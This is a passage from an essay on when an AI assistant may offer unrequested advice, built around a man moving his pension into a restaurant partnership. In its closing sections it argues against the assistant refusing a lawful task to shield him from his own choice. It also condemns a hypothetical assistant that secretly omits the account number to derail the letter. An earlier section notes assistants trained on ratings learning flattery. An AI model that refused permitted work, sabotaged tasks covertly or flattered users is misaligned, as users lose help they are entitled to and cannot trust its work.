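This casts some doubt on the suggestion that an unsure adviser should ask whether advice would be welcome. However, the assistant in the experiment offered to do people's work for them, which suggests that they can't do it well. Telling the man that partners may be liable for a firm's debts suggests only that he may not have heard this. The participants were also imagining a brief exchange at work and reporting what they would feel and do, so we don't know how they would react to a real warning that saved them money.

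### Borrowed standing

If today's AI assistants have no interests, they have no stake in the man's pension. Even if an assistant did have something to lose, that would entitle it to speak up only for its own sake, as the café owner may, and not for the man's good.

An assistant with no standing of its own might still speak for someone who has it. If the man's wife asks an assistant to pass on the message that she hasn't agreed to the transfer, the complaint is hers. The man can also lend an assistant his own authority over his affairs by telling it, "Warn me if you ever see me doing something stupid with money." That permission lasts until he withdraws it, which he can do whenever he likes. A company can't create the same permission by switching on a setting called "financial guidance" and leaving him to find it, because he doesn't agree to a setting by failing to look for it.

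A business that already has a relationship with a user may be able to lend its standing to the assistant. A pension provider, for example, is responsible for sending the user's money to the right place, so it may use an assistant it runs to warn them about a suspicious account. The company that makes a general-purpose assistant is more like the maker of the user's word processor. Few people would think a software firm was entitled to comment on their retirement because they had used its product to write a letter.

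A company that makes an AI assistant has two kinds of standing. Like anyone else, it may warn people of a danger they probably don't know about, as a passer-by may warn a man about an unsafe bridge. It may also decide what its own product will take part in, and so refuse to let the assistant help with fraud. It can pass both on to the assistant, but neither gives the company a general licence to look after people.

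Its commercial interest doesn't cancel this standing, since a paid lifeguard has as much right to shout a warning as a volunteer. But that interest can distort which warnings people get. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, lists among its goals both protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" and keeping the models from causing serious harm to users or others. A company worried about lawsuits may want its assistant to add a warning to every letter about money, whether or not the warning is informative. Such a warning may seem meant to help the man but mainly protect the company.

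A company that wants to keep its customers may be tempted in the opposite direction. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Assistants trained to earn such ratings may learn to give users confident verdicts on their partners and to keep quiet about unwelcome facts.

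### What the companies' rules leave open

Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude that sets out what Claude is, how it should behave and which values it should hold (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, because rules work badly in situations that nobody foresaw. The company keeps absolute prohibitions, called "hard constraints", for some especially dangerous behaviour. Formatting a letter to a pension provider is plainly not such behaviour, so on this approach Claude should use its judgement to decide whether to give an unrequested warning.

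The constitution gives more direction about moralising. According to Lawfare, it includes a norm of reticence, under which Claude should give a balanced account of different views rather than argue for one. Lawfare compares this to John Rawls's search for principles that people with very different views of life could all accept. A reticent assistant wouldn't tell the man that a secure old age is worth more than a few years of running a restaurant with his friend. It could still tell him about the debts, because people on both sides of that question would want to know about them.

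Holding back isn't perfectly neutral, and Anthropic admits that its framework isn't either. Putting individual choice first takes a side against traditions that give more weight to the family. Some families would expect a man of sixty to ask his sister before risking his pension, and to them an assistant that treated the money as his concern alone would seem to be encouraging him to behave badly.

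Even a balanced list of options can be an intrusion. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that AI systems can weaken people's control over big, irreversible choices while offering them plenty of options, because the systems influence which futures look realistic or responsible. Suppose the assistant formats the letter and adds three other uses for the money, ranked by expected income. Without telling the man to do anything, it has reopened a decision he had made, and the ranking leaves out his reason for making it.

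Published rules at least let people see what a company is trying to do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so they can question it. But a model's behaviour can differ from the rules. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) warns that Claude may not always live up to its ideals.

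A company's choice also affects far more people than a neighbour's, so Radzik's warning about a general policy of stepping in applies more strongly to the company. One neighbour's remark hardly changes what is private, but a company that decides its assistant should comment on risky uses of money sets a policy for everyone who uses the assistant to write about money. Even if each comment is harmless, people may no longer feel they can use the assistant for a private matter without having to discuss it.

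### A duty of loyalty

One response to the conflict of interest is to change the company's legal duties. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes treating conversational agents as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or doctor, has a duty to act in another person's best interests because they are in a position to take advantage of that person. The duty would fall on the companies that design and run the assistants, so nobody would have to decide whether a machine can have duties to anyone.

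The central requirement is loyalty. A company couldn't use its position to benefit itself at the user's expense, and it would have to disclose conflicts of interest. If payday lenders had funded a platform, for example, its assistant would have to say so when someone asked about a small-business loan. The company would also have to keep users' information confidential and couldn't keep people talking if this harmed their mental health. Erickson accepts that telling users they are mistaken may make them less satisfied in the short run, but thinks they would trust an honest assistant more in the long run.

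One worry is that an assistant with a duty to pursue people's best interests would start running their lives. Erickson replies that it should be a trusted adviser, not a moral authority. It could refuse to help with something illegal or highly unethical but still give an adult information about vaping, perhaps with a warning about the risks. If someone showed clear signs of a gambling problem, it might suggest a helpline. How far it should intervene would depend on how severe, likely and immediate the harm was, and whether it affected other people.

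This answers the charge of paternalism fairly well, since the assistant would leave most decisions to the user. It answers the charge of meddling less well, because advisers can meddle too. If the accountant rang the man every week with her opinion, she wouldn't be taking over his decision, but he could still tell her to mind her own business.

An AI assistant also differs from a lawyer or doctor in the scope of its role. People hire a lawyer for a particular matter, which limits what she may raise unasked. If she is handling a lease, she should mention a dangerous clause, but her duty of loyalty doesn't entitle her to comment on her client's marriage. People use a general-purpose assistant for almost everything, so if its duty to act in their best interests were equally broad, it would have a reason to comment on almost everything.

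Erickson thinks companies acquire these duties by designing assistants to behave like advisers. That is a good reason to hold the companies responsible for the advice their assistants give, but not to let the assistants give more of it. By setting herself up as Jane Fairfax's patron, Mrs Elton may have come to owe Jane some care in choosing a position for her, but she didn't gain a right to look for one.

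The most useful part of the proposal is therefore the duty not to exploit people. A company that earns money from a pension provider should tell the man so before its assistant advises him to leave his savings there. It can do this without claiming any standing to tell him how to live. Loyalty may also require the assistant to mention a serious danger it notices while doing what he asked, as the lawyer mentions the clause.

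### The transfer letter

The man has now pasted in his letter and asked the assistant to format it. The assistant could do this without comment, add one factual warning, urge him repeatedly not to send it, or refuse to help.

If the letter shows only that he is putting his savings into a restaurant, the assistant should format it and say nothing else. He already knows that restaurants can fail, and he might reasonably feel lectured if he got a general reminder when he had only asked for formatting. Silence here needn't be contemptuous, because it doesn't rest on a judgement that he is too foolish to listen.

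But suppose the letter says that he is joining the business as a partner and, as in the accountant's case, he doesn't know that this puts his house at risk. The assistant could format the letter and add one sentence saying that partners can be personally liable for a firm's debts, so he may want to check the agreement before he signs. The warning is specific to the letter, and he can easily check or ignore it. Almost anyone would want to know about such a danger, and the assistant can mention it without taking a view on how he should spend his retirement. The experiments suggest that even this may irritate him slightly, but that matters much less than the risk to his house.

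The two closures are a harder case. If the assistant already has the information because he has asked it about the address before, it could mention them once in the same way. It shouldn't search the restaurant's history for something to warn him about, just as a bystander shouldn't listen through the wall to find out whether the neighbours' quarrel is any of his business.

Repeated urging has no such justification. Once the man has replied that he knows about the debts, the assistant has nothing to add, and it has no relationship with him or stake in the outcome that would entitle it to plead. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could also press him more often than the neighbour could, for example by bringing up the restaurant every time he asked for a recipe. It may speak again if something new comes up. If a later draft shows that the "friend" is someone he has met only online,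 who wants the money today and has told him to keep it secret, the assistant should warn him plainly that this looks like a fraud.

An assistant can defend refusing a task that would wrong somebody on the ground that it is only declining to take part. If the man asks it to add his wife's signature without her knowledge, the company can properly refuse to let its product help deceive her, even if it has no standing in his life. But he is asking for help with a lawful letter about his own money. If the assistant refuses in order to protect him from his decision, it uses his need for help to pressure him, though refusing may seem more modest than urging. This is milder than his sister keeping the transfer form, because he can format the letter himself, but the motive is the same.

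An assistant that won't help should at least say so. If asked to format a man's letter to his pension provider, it might instead agree but secretly leave out the account number, hoping that the provider would return the letter and he would reconsider. He could argue with a refusal or take the letter elsewhere, but he couldn't object to interference he didn't know about.
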